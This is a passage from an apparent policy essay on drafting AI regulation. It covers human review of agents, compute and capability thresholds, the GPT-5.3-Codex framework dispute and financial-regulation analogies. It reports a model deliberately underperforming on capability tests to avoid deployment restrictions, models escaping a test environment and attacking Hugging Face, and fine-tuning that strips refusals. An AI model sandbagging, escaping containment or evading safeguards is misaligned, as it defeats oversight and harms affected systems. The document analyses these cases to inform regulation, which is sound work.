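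Planted decisions must never reach a real applicant. They must also resemble the agent's actual mistakes, so a firm should not be free to write easy ones for its own staff. Real errors found through complaints are a good source. Reviewers who know that some cases are planted may be more alert, which would inflate the results but also improve the review. Seeding would be disproportionate for a small business that makes a few decisions a week.

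A reviewer may have the authority to stop an agent on paper but be unable to use it in practice because they must clear 180 cases an hour. Real authority is harder to measure than formal authority is to grant, but an inspector can ask when someone last used the power, whether they needed a manager's consent and what happened to them afterwards. A drill will show whether the stop works. ESMA's briefing recommends that a trader who wants to dismiss a warning should have to do something active, such as re-entering the order's details. Above a higher limit, a "hard block" applies that the trader cannot lift alone. A company could likewise make its reviewer type the payee and the amount before releasing an unusual payment. The reviewer could still do this without thinking, but the typing would prevent them from releasing several hundred payments an hour.

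Reversibility determines when review has to happen. Safin and Balta stress that it is a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A draft or a pending record is easy to correct, while a payment or a final filing is not. A firm can therefore review reversible actions afterwards and require advance approval only for the rest. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, eight of the lender's 1,000 daily decisions would need advance approval, and reviewers could spend about 42 minutes on each in the same 5.6 hours. The real proportion in lending would be much higher, because nearly half of the actions Anthropic counted were in software engineering. Even when an action is formally reversible, the reversal may come too late for the person affected. A bank can reverse a mortgage refusal in a minute,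 but someone else may already have bought the house.

All these tests assume that a human is the right safeguard. Willison accepts that, for programming agents, automatically checking each action is better than constantly asking for approval, although in the figures he discusses, the check still let through 11% of the harmful actions. A law should leave room for such checks among its duties but not count them as human review, because a firm could then escape the law by having one program approve another.

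### Rewording the draft

The definition of a "covered agent" in the previous section excluded actions that a person had "fixed beforehand", which left an opening for the employee who clicks "approve". ESMA's approach can close it:

> A person has fixed an action beforehand only if that person decided to take it and chose each of its important terms, such as the recipient, the amount and the timing. A person who approves or copies terms that the software proposed has not chosen them.

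This definition excludes the standing order for the rent and covers the payment queue, however many people click to approve the payments. It also covers a mail program that writes replies and can send them when the user taps a button. That is a real drawback of the wording, and it is acceptable only if the duties on low-risk software are light.

If human review never takes an agent outside the law, a firm may wonder why it should pay for any. The answer is to give credit for review in the duties. A firm that reviews properly could, for example, report less often or face fewer outside audits:

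> The regulator may reduce a duty under this law if the operator proves that a natural person examines each irreversible action before it takes effect, understands the software's output and the other relevant information, can refuse or change the action without anyone's consent, and catches enough of the errors planted to test the review.

This borrows California's description of a reviewer and also requires evidence that the review works. The firm bears the burden of proof, which is reasonable because it holds the logs. "Sufficient" needs a figure for each sector, since missing one error in ten is tolerable for hotel bookings but not for drug doses. The reduction should also lapse when the workload outgrows the staff. If the lender's volume doubles and it hires nobody, the reviewer's time for each decision falls from 20 seconds to ten.

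## Setting capability, compute and size thresholds

When a legal duty depends on a numerical threshold, firms know exactly how far they can go before the duty applies, and some will stop just short. The resulting cluster of firms or products on the unregulated side of the threshold is called bunching. Regulators saw it in company accounts and payday lending long before anyone proposed regulating AI by counting computer operations.

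### Leases just below 90%

From 1976 until 2019, American accounting rules divided leases into two kinds. A company had to record a capital lease on its balance sheet as a debt, much as if it had borrowed money to buy the asset. It could leave an operating lease off the balance sheet and mention it only in the notes. A lease counted as a capital lease if it met any one of four tests:

1. It transferred ownership of the asset to the company by the end.
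2. It gave the company an option to buy the asset at a bargain price.
3. It ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life.
4. The payments, discounted to their present value, came to at least 90% of the asset's value.

Suppose an airline leased a $50 million aircraft. If the payments were worth $45 million, or 90% of the aircraft's value, the whole sum appeared as debt, but if the two sides agreed on $44.9 million, none of it did. An insurer could also replace the airline as guarantor of the aircraft's value at the end of the lease. The leasing company was just as safe, but the guarantee no longer counted towards the airline's 90%.

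SEC staff (2005) found that lease terms generally "approach, but do not cross" these lines. The staff blamed the all-or-nothing treatment, which produced very different accounts for leases with similar economic results. Posner, a lawyer at Cooley, reported the staff's estimate that American companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases that appeared only in the notes to their accounts. The staff extrapolated this figure from 200 companies. It overstates the gaming because it includes ordinary leases, such as a shop's five-year lease of its premises, that nobody had designed to avoid a test.

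Meeting any one of the four tests was enough, the same form recommended earlier for lists of covered activities. It failed here because the two parties could adjust all four in the same negotiation. Joining measures with "or" helps only if a firm cannot easily lower all of them at once.

In 2016 the accounting standard-setter issued a fix, effective for listed companies in 2019, that made the old thresholds matter much less. Companies now record nearly all leases longer than 12 months as debts. The old distinction still affects how a company reports the cost in its profits, but a lease at 89.9% no longer stays off the balance sheet. The 12-month limit is itself a new threshold, so a company that signs a one-year lease must add any renewal period it is reasonably certain to use.

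### Payday loans longer than 91 days

In 2006 the Military Lending Act capped the cost of consumer credit for American service members and their families at 36% a year. Congress left it to the Department of Defense to define which credit the cap covered. The department wanted to avoid cutting off ordinary borrowing, so its 2007 rules covered only a few products. A payday loan was covered only if it was closed-end (a fixed sum with a fixed repayment schedule), for no more than $2,000, and for no longer than 91 days.

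This definition covered only loans that met all of its conditions, including two numerical limits. Lenders could avoid it by offering a loan for 92 days, a loan for $2,001 or a credit line the borrower could draw on repeatedly. They redesigned their loans in these ways, and borrowers still got quick, expensive cash.

The redesign could even pay for itself. At 300% a year, a borrower who owes $1,000 pays about $750 in interest over 91 days and about $1,480 over 180 days. In the terms used earlier, the lost product value was negative, because the loan outside the definition was more profitable.

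In 2015 the department replaced the list with the broad definition of credit from general consumer-lending law. The cap now covers most credit for personal, family or household purposes if it carries a finance charge or the borrower repays it in more than four instalments. The main exceptions are home loans and loans secured by the car or other goods they are used to buy.

The new definition still contains a numerical threshold, and lenders still design loans to fall just outside it. "Pay in four" loans, popular with online shops, charge no interest and have exactly four instalments. But a lender can stay outside the definition only by giving up the finance charge, which was the main source of the harm. Late fees can still make such a loan expensive, but it is much better than a 92-day loan at 300%.

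### Counting training compute

The best-known numbers in AI law measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the threshold in the EU AI Act and below the one in California's SB 53.

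| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Other measures | The Commission can designate a model below the line after looking at its abilities, users and other features | The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
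| Can the developer contest it? | Yes, by showing that its model is an exception | No |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |

Both laws count compute beyond the first training run. Under the AI Act's preamble, the total includes work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating artificial training data. Under SB 53, it includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Otherwise, a developer could stay below SB 53's threshold by ending the official training run at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and calling the rest "product improvement".

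Compute thresholds are harder to apply when one firm modifies another's model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which few customers could afford. SB 53 is similarly lenient, because its threshold depends on how much computing the firm itself used.

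These rules protect small firms that adapt a large model for uses such as legal research. But the compute used in a modification is a poor measure of its danger. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, with a negligible share of the original compute. A rule on modification therefore also needs a condition that doesn't depend on compute. For example, the modifier could take on the relevant duties if it removes or weakens a safeguard that the original developer relied on.

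### What training compute misses

The compute total for a distilled model depends heavily on what the regulator counts. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes one trillion tokens of training text for a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate, and the smaller model trains on five trillion tokens in all. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and training the smaller model takes about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total is about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or about a sixth of the EU threshold.

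If the regulator also counted the large model's own training, the small model would be at almost four times the threshold. The AI Act's preamble mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. Counting the larger model's training every time would go too far, because even a tiny speech-recognition model might then be assigned a very large model's compute. A better rule would require testing for any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, and base the distilled model's duties on the results.

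Developers can also improve a model's results without increasing its training compute, by using more computation after training. They can let the model reason for longer, try a task several times and keep the best answer, or work on a problem for many hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre found that the model, built for programming, kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. A test that stopped after an hour would have shown less of the model's ability.

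Training compute is still useful as an early warning because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A drafter needs a capability threshold for duties that depend on what a finished model can do, meaning a level of measured or estimated ability at which extra duties begin.

### Test scores can move too

A capability threshold is closer to the risk than a compute threshold, but someone has to choose how to run and score the test. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 56% chance of passing under that rule:

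1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.56.

If a law sets a pass mark without fixing the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools, a developer can choose conditions that keep its model below the mark. For example, the developer could allow only one attempt at a test that the model would almost always fail on a single try.

Anyone testing a model against a capability threshold must also decide how to score refusals. On a biology test, one earlier model declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold in biology, it counts refusals as correct answers. This is a sensible precaution because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

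The model may also lower its own score. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. This can keep a model below the threshold even if nobody at the company intends it. A legal test should therefore require the developer to check for deliberate underperformance and, if the developer can't rule it out, to assume the higher plausible score.

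### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public fight over an AI capability threshold in the United States was about a condition the developer could not measure well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels, High and Critical, in areas that include cybersecurity. A model is rated High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

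SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives such policies legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about its compliance. The developer largely chooses its own thresholds, but breaking the framework's rules can cost it up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, including 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

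In the High cybersecurity row of the framework's table, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy. The risks column describes a model that gets round OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

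In the system card, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained within days that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy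 group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on the proxy tests. Internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment.

OpenAI's reading has more support in the text than its critics acknowledged. The safeguards column has "risk-specific" in its heading, so a reader may check the neighbouring column for the risk each safeguard addresses. The only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that mentions autonomy. Under a second table, OpenAI should also prepare a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. This provision would be partly redundant if every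 model rated High for cybersecurity already needed such safeguards.

The critics still have the better reading. Where the framework limits a safeguard to external or large-scale internal deployment, it states the limit in the safeguards column, and it could have stated an autonomy condition there too. Their reading doesn't make the second table redundant, because that table extends the requirement to models rated High in other areas, such as biology. A company that writes an ambiguous rule for itself also should not expect outsiders to accept the reading that favours it.

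The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but a model can improve without reaching a threshold. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of such models for five months and saw signs of a low tendency to misbehave. It acknowledged, however, that this monitoring, which checked actions only afterwards, would not meet the standard for a full report on safeguards.

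The dispute would have mattered less if OpenAI had treated both conditions in the same way. It resolved doubt about cyber capability in favour of applying the safeguards, and doubt about autonomy in favour of leaving them out. A drafter should state the default for every condition that is hard to measure. OpenAI could have kept its exception with a clause such as this:

> If a model is High for cybersecurity, or if we cannot rule this out, we will put misalignment safeguards in place before large-scale internal use. We may omit them only if a test we published before rating the model shows that it lacks long-range autonomy.

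Under this wording, having no reliable test would leave the safeguards in force.

### After the July 2026 incident

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

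The incident does not prove that the February complaint was right, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, whose abilities are weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do months earlier. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, so if that model also had long-range autonomy, the safeguards were required even on the company's own reading. OpenAI also reported in July that a different model, built to work for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. This weakens the case for using proxies to show that a model lacks autonomy.

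A second dispute concerned the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Several experts thought the July models qualified. Johnston agreed but pointed out that "all severity levels" was open to dispute, because the flaws used in the attack might not have included the most serious kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

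The next time OpenAI was in doubt, it chose caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Later that month it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. These steps show that a vaguely worded threshold can still change what a company does, at least after a serious accident has drawn attention to it.

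No authority has publicly decided the February complaint. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the July incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent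 reports.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws do not depend on whether a model was High or Critical, or on how to read "in conjunction with", so the lawsuit may end without settling what the framework required. General law can still apply when a specific trigger is unclear, though in this case it applied only after the harm.

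### Four repairs

These cases suggest several ways to make a threshold harder to game. Each has a drawback, and they work best for different kinds of threshold.

| Repair | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures joined by "or" | Training compute, number of users or test results | Covers more harmless products |
| Rebuttable presumption | The AI Act presumes high capability above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but a developer can argue otherwise | Someone has to judge the arguments |
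| Margin below the line | A developer reports a model at half the threshold | Creates a second line |
| Look-back period | A platform counts as large if it was large in any of the past 12 months | Can miss a firm that is growing fast |

Joining several thresholds with "or", so that meeting any one is enough, is useful when a developer would find it hard to stay below all of them at once. A developer can reduce training compute by distillation, but the smaller model may still attract many users and score well on tests. However, adding thresholds also brings in more harmless products. If three independent thresholds each wrongly cover 5% of harmless products, together they wrongly cover about 14%.

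A rebuttable presumption, which treats a system as covered unless the firm proves it should not be, can correct some of these errors. But the AI Act's presumption corrects only over-coverage. For models below the threshold, the Act relies on the Commission's separate power to designate them, which the Commission can use only after it finds out that they exist. A presumption also works badly if the firm can choose its own test, as the difficulty of measuring autonomy shows.

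A margin gives the regulator early notice and allows for errors in measurement. The AI Act sets a deadline instead of a lower number. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. OpenAI's warning tests are another kind of margin, since the company treats a model that passes them as High even though passing doesn't prove that it is. Firms may also gather just below the margin, but this does little harm if the only duty there is to send a short report, because they gain little by avoiding it.

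Look-back periods suit numbers that can fall as well as rise, such as users, revenue and spending. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer cannot escape by having one weak quarter. However, a start-up that earns $600 million in its first year does not become a large developer until the following January. For a fast-moving industry, a better measure would be the higher of the previous year's revenue and four times the last three months' revenue.

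The lease and payday-loan repairs went further by changing what a party had to do to escape the rules. If the old limits had just been moved to 95% or 120 days, leases and loans would have clustered just outside the new limits. A drafter should therefore consider whether the number measures the right thing before adding a margin or a look-back period to it.

### Eight hours without human input

Suppose a regulator is worried about agents that work alone for long periods and writes this rule:

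> An agent that operates for more than eight hours without human input must have a human supervisor.

A firm could escape the duty by making its agent ask an employee "Continue?" every 7 hours and 59 minutes. Over 60 hours of work, the employee would answer seven times, which would take 70 seconds in total at ten seconds an answer.

The firm could also stop the agent after seven hours and start a new one that reads the first one's notes. It could run 100 agents for an hour each and get 100 hours of work with no run over the limit. It might argue that an incoming email from a customer is "human input". Even if nobody tried to escape the rule, it would miss many risky agents, because an agent can empty a bank account in the first minute.

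Changing eight hours to four would only double the number of prompts. The rule should instead measure how much an agent can do between one real human decision and the next:

> A deployment must have a human supervisor if its permissions allow it to do any of the following between one human decision and the next: (a) work for more than eight hours in total, (b) take more than 200 actions outside itself, or (c) commit its user to pay more than €1,000. These totals include all copies and sub-agents working on the same task, and a pause, restart or handover does not reset them. A human decision counts only if a person examines what the software has done since the last such decision and chooses what it may do next. Answering a request to continue does not count. The duty ends only when the permissions have stayed within every limit for six months.

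The figures are placeholders, and a regulator would need to set the actual ones for each sector. With this wording, neither the prompt at 7 hours and 59 minutes nor the restart has any effect. The 100 agents count as one, and together they reach eight hours in under five minutes. The last sentence sets a look-back period, so briefly cutting the agent's permissions does not end the duty.

A firm can still escape the rule by limiting the agent to 200 actions and €1,000 before a person examines its work, but this is a good outcome because it reduces the damage the agent can do. The rule therefore needs no margin to catch firms that stay just under these limits. A spending cap of €999 is no more suspicious than one of €500, whereas a prompt at 7 hours and 59 minutes only helps the firm avoid the rule.

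Two weaknesses remain. A tired employee may "examine" the work by glancing at it, so the regulator still needs the tests of real review from the previous section. Condition (a) also covers some harmless uses, such as a large team of agents that spends ten minutes checking a document. A drafter could delete the condition if the agents' permissions are reliably enforced, but it is worth keeping for agents able to hack around their permissions, since limits on actions and spending may not restrain them.

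### The case for bright lines

All these repairs make a rule longer and harder to apply, so a plain numerical threshold is sometimes better. A regulator can check training compute against a developer's records and cloud bills without judging anyone's purpose. By contrast, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was still unresolved ten months after the model's release, partly because it depended on an ability that nobody could measure reliably.

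Small firms benefit most from this certainty. On an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training in 2023 and 2024, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about seven million chip-hours at typical efficiency. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. A start-up with a training budget of $100,000 can tell that it is far below the threshold without paying a lawyer. A vague test such as "highly capable model" would leave the start-up unsure and give officials more room to favour some companies.

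Rules that rely on judgment also have practical problems. The SEC staff responded to the lease findings by recommending standards based more on objectives and less on fixed lines. Posner remarked that the staff seemed to forget how much trouble accountants were having with one such standard for audits. The eventual lease standard still used a fixed line, but set it at 12 months, so most of the important leases were clearly on the regulated side.

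Like other formal definitions, a bright-line threshold works well for duties that cost little to meet, such as registering a model or reporting its training compute. It is also useful for exempting small firms, provided that a firm loses the exemption if its product proves dangerous. Expensive duties need a functional test or one of the repairs above.

Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes outdated. As chips get cheaper, more small firms will be able to afford 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, while better training methods will let other developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep exempting small firms and lower it to keep covering dangerous models, and cannot do both with one number. The law should state which of these purposes the threshold serves, so that whoever revises it knows which error matters more.

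## Covering activity split across companies, suppliers and sub-agents

The eight-hour rule drafted above counts every copy and sub-agent in one deployment towards the same limit. A firm can still divide the work among several companies, each of which then argues that its own share is too small, too foreign or too incomplete to carry a duty. Banks used this tactic with swaps, Enron used it with debts, and people use it when they split large amounts of cash into smaller bank transactions. Lawmakers have responded by adding the pieces together and by looking for whoever controls the whole activity and gains or loses from it.

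### Removing the guarantee

American swap rules apply abroad only if the foreign activity has a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce, or if the regulator needs to prevent evasion. The standard example is the insurer AIG. Its London business sold swaps that its American parent guaranteed, and in 2008 the losses led to a government rescue of about $182 billion.

The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance with Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) set out which foreign trades the agency would cover. If a US company guaranteed a foreign affiliate's swaps, the affiliate had to count all its dealing towards the registration threshold, as a US firm would. An affiliate without a guarantee counted mainly its trades with US counterparties and with guaranteed affiliates. So if two US banks dropped the guarantees behind their London affiliates, trades between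 those affiliates no longer counted towards either affiliate's threshold.

The guidance defined guarantees by substance rather than form and included keepwells, which are a parent's promises to keep an affiliate solvent. But it described all these arrangements as "explicit" support, so a bank could escape by making no promise at all. A separate provision covered "conduit" affiliates, which pass their risk back to the United States through mirror-image swaps within the group. A footnote generally excluded affiliates of registered swap dealers from this provision, and the largest banks all had a registered dealer in the group.

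The idea of dropping the guarantees may predate the final guidance. In a Reuters investigation, a former bank official recalled the banks' lawyer asking in 2012, "What happens if you just stop guaranteeing these transactions?" (Levinson 2015, *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*). The lawyer said the idea came up only after the guidance appeared. In August 2013 the dealers' main trade association privately sent its members standard wording for removing the guarantees (Greenberger 2018, *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy*). By mid-2014 the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts, by one lawyer's estimate. JP Morgan told a hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

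Between January 2013 and August 2014, the monthly volume attributed to American banks in the market where dealers trade euro interest-rate swaps with each other fell from over $1 trillion to $125 billion. Levinson reports that the banks were trading as much as before, but through London affiliates that now appeared in the data as European.

The missing guarantees probably do not explain the whole fall, because the period begins six months before the guidance. Dodd-Frank also required dealers to trade common swaps on open platforms, and *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2018) finds that euro swap trading between dealers moved from the United States to Europe in a pattern consistent with avoiding that requirement.

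Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, found a similar split in wider data on interest-rate swaps. Trading between institutions in the United States fell by nearly half, while American customers increased their use of swaps and American banks' worldwide activity held steady. Beylin concludes that rules protecting customers are harder to escape by moving abroad than rules about dealings between financial institutions. For AI agents, this suggests attaching duties to the company that deals with the customer, because the servers and sub-agents it uses can move much more easily.

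### Whether the risk left too

The banks argued that removing guarantees made the United States safer, because an American parent would no longer have a legal duty to pay if its London affiliate failed. SIFMA, a bank lobby group, told its members in a 2014 memo that regulators should encourage the practice instead of calling it evasion. Bank executives also told Levinson that European exchanges were turning American banks away to stay outside the CFTC's reach, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave.

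The critics replied that a parent company often pays anyway. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of mostly academic economists and lawyers, said in its statement *Regulating Cross-Border Swaps Transactions of US Banking Affiliates* (2015) that implicit guarantees "are often as strong as explicit ones". The CFTC's own guidance gave the example of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which in 2007 lent money to two failing Cayman Islands funds that it had no legal obligation to support.

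Prices provide some evidence for the critics. Clients who lost a guarantee should have demanded better terms, as one hedge fund's lawyer said, but investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed. Clients may have expected the parent to pay anyway, or they may have had no bargaining power, as JP Morgan's ultimatum suggests. In either case, the banks escaped while their products lost almost no value.

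The critics have the better argument about risk, but a test of implicit support requires someone to predict what a parent would do in a crisis. To avoid this, Greenberger and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform proposed, in a comment on the draft guidance, presuming that a parent will support its foreign affiliates unless it has clearly told the market that it will not. The CFTC did not adopt the idea.

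### The repair that the regulator withdrew

In 2015 CFTC chairman Timothy Massad proposed to cover an offshore affiliate whenever its results appeared in its American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee from the parent. Massad called this line "both reasonable and very bright", according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. The CFTC used the consolidation test in its 2016 rules on collateral. In October 2016 it proposed extending the test to registration, but withdrew that proposal in 2020.

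The CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020) narrowed "guarantee" to arrangements that give the other party a legally enforceable right to collect from the guarantor. The agency acknowledged that keepwells and similar arrangements can send risk back to the United States much as guarantees do. It preferred the narrower test because a bank can have trouble finding out what support its trading partner receives from that partner's corporate group.

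Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, answered that a global bank unable to tell whether its own group guarantees its swaps should not be a global bank. This is a good answer for the bank that receives the support, but not for its counterparty. A duty to disclose the support would have solved the problem for both firms.

The CFTC's 2020 rule added a category for large, risky foreign subsidiaries. According to *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert*, these would have to register at the same thresholds as an American firm. However, the category leaves out subsidiaries of groups that the Federal Reserve supervises, and the CFTC had predicted that it would contain "few, if any" firms. Berkovitz noticed that the size test also applies to each subsidiary separately, so a group near the limit can set up another subsidiary to stay under it.

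In December 2025 the CFTC's staff let firms use the narrow definition for further duties, including central clearing and public reporting. Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Relief to Simplify Cross-Border Swaps Regulation* (2026) explains that the relief has no end date and that firms may also disregard the conduit test for these duties. Banks had begun deleting guarantees twelve years earlier to escape regulation, and the staff's relief made this tactic more effective.

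### Enron's outside investor

Massad's line would have been only as strong as the accounting rules on consolidation, which companies had already learned to escape. In the 1990s an American company could set up a special purpose entity, a separate company created for one transaction, and leave its debts off its own balance sheet. The main condition was that an independent investor put at risk equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. The sponsoring company could guarantee loans for much of the rest.

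Enron, an energy company, used one such entity, Chewco, to buy out a partner in 1997. Enron's auditors saw evidence that about $11.4 million had come from an unrelated bank, enough to satisfy the 3% test for an entity with $380 million in assets. According to Oil and Gas Investor, they learned years later that Enron had arranged cash collateral for half of the equity. The bank was therefore risking only about 1.5% of Chewco's assets, and Enron should have included Chewco's debts in its accounts from the start. Enron restated several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy weeks later.

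Chewco broke the 3% rule, so a better auditor might have caught the violation. But the rule was also weak when companies obeyed it, because an outsider who supplies 3% of an entity's money rarely runs it. The standard-setter's draft replacement mentioned 10%, but IAS Plus explained that a company would have had to justify even that much equity by comparing it with the losses the entity might suffer.

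The final rule, known as FIN 46, took effect in 2003. It required the party that would absorb most of an entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected returns to consolidate the entity, whoever owned the shares.

Bankers soon found a way to sell the risk of loss. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* describes notes that passed most of that risk to hedge funds, so that the funds would have to consolidate the deal instead of the bank. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that North American banks accepted costly restructuring to keep commercial-paper entities off their books. They also found that banks sponsored fewer of these entities once the rule was proposed, so the rule affected the activity itself as well as the paperwork.

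After the 2008 crisis the standard-setter dropped the calculation. Since 2010 a company must consolidate such an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant. A bank that still chooses the assets can no longer avoid consolidation by selling 51% of the losses. But because the test requires both conditions, partners who truly share the power may all be exempt. Accountants need at most one company to report each debt, but a safety law does not need to copy this limit because it can make several companies responsible at once.

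### Adding up the pieces

The CFTC's registration threshold for swap dealers handles splitting better. To see whether it must register, a firm adds up its own swap dealing over the past 12 months and that of all affiliates under common control. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract or otherwise". The agency feared that without this rule firms would spread their dealing among several unregistered affiliates.

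Adding up dealing across a corporate group can produce odd results if only some affiliates must count the whole group's total. An early draft of guidance on swap dealing made American affiliates count the whole group's dealing, but let foreign affiliates count only the dealing of foreign affiliates. ISDA, the dealers' trade association, gave the example of a group with $500 million of swaps in its American affiliate and $7.6 billion in its foreign one. The American affiliate would have had to register because the group's total of $8.1 billion exceeded the $8 billion threshold, while the much larger foreign affiliate would not. The final guidance applied the same principles to every affiliate.

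Aggregation works only on activity that the person counting can see. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must treat several transactions on one day as one if they know that the same person is behind them. A customer can avoid the report by splitting the cash across five banks or five days. In 1986 Congress therefore made it an offence, called structuring, to split a transaction to evade the report, even if the money is legal.

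Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Staff explained that they would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, then provided a limousine and an employee to take Ratzlaf to nearby banks. Ratzlaf bought a cashier's cheque for just under $10,000 at each bank and was convicted of structuring transactions to avoid the reporting rules. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied only to "willful" violations, so the prosecution had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was a crime, not just that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report.

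Congress removed that requirement about eight months later, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that a person knew avoiding the report was illegal. They must still prove that the person meant to avoid it.

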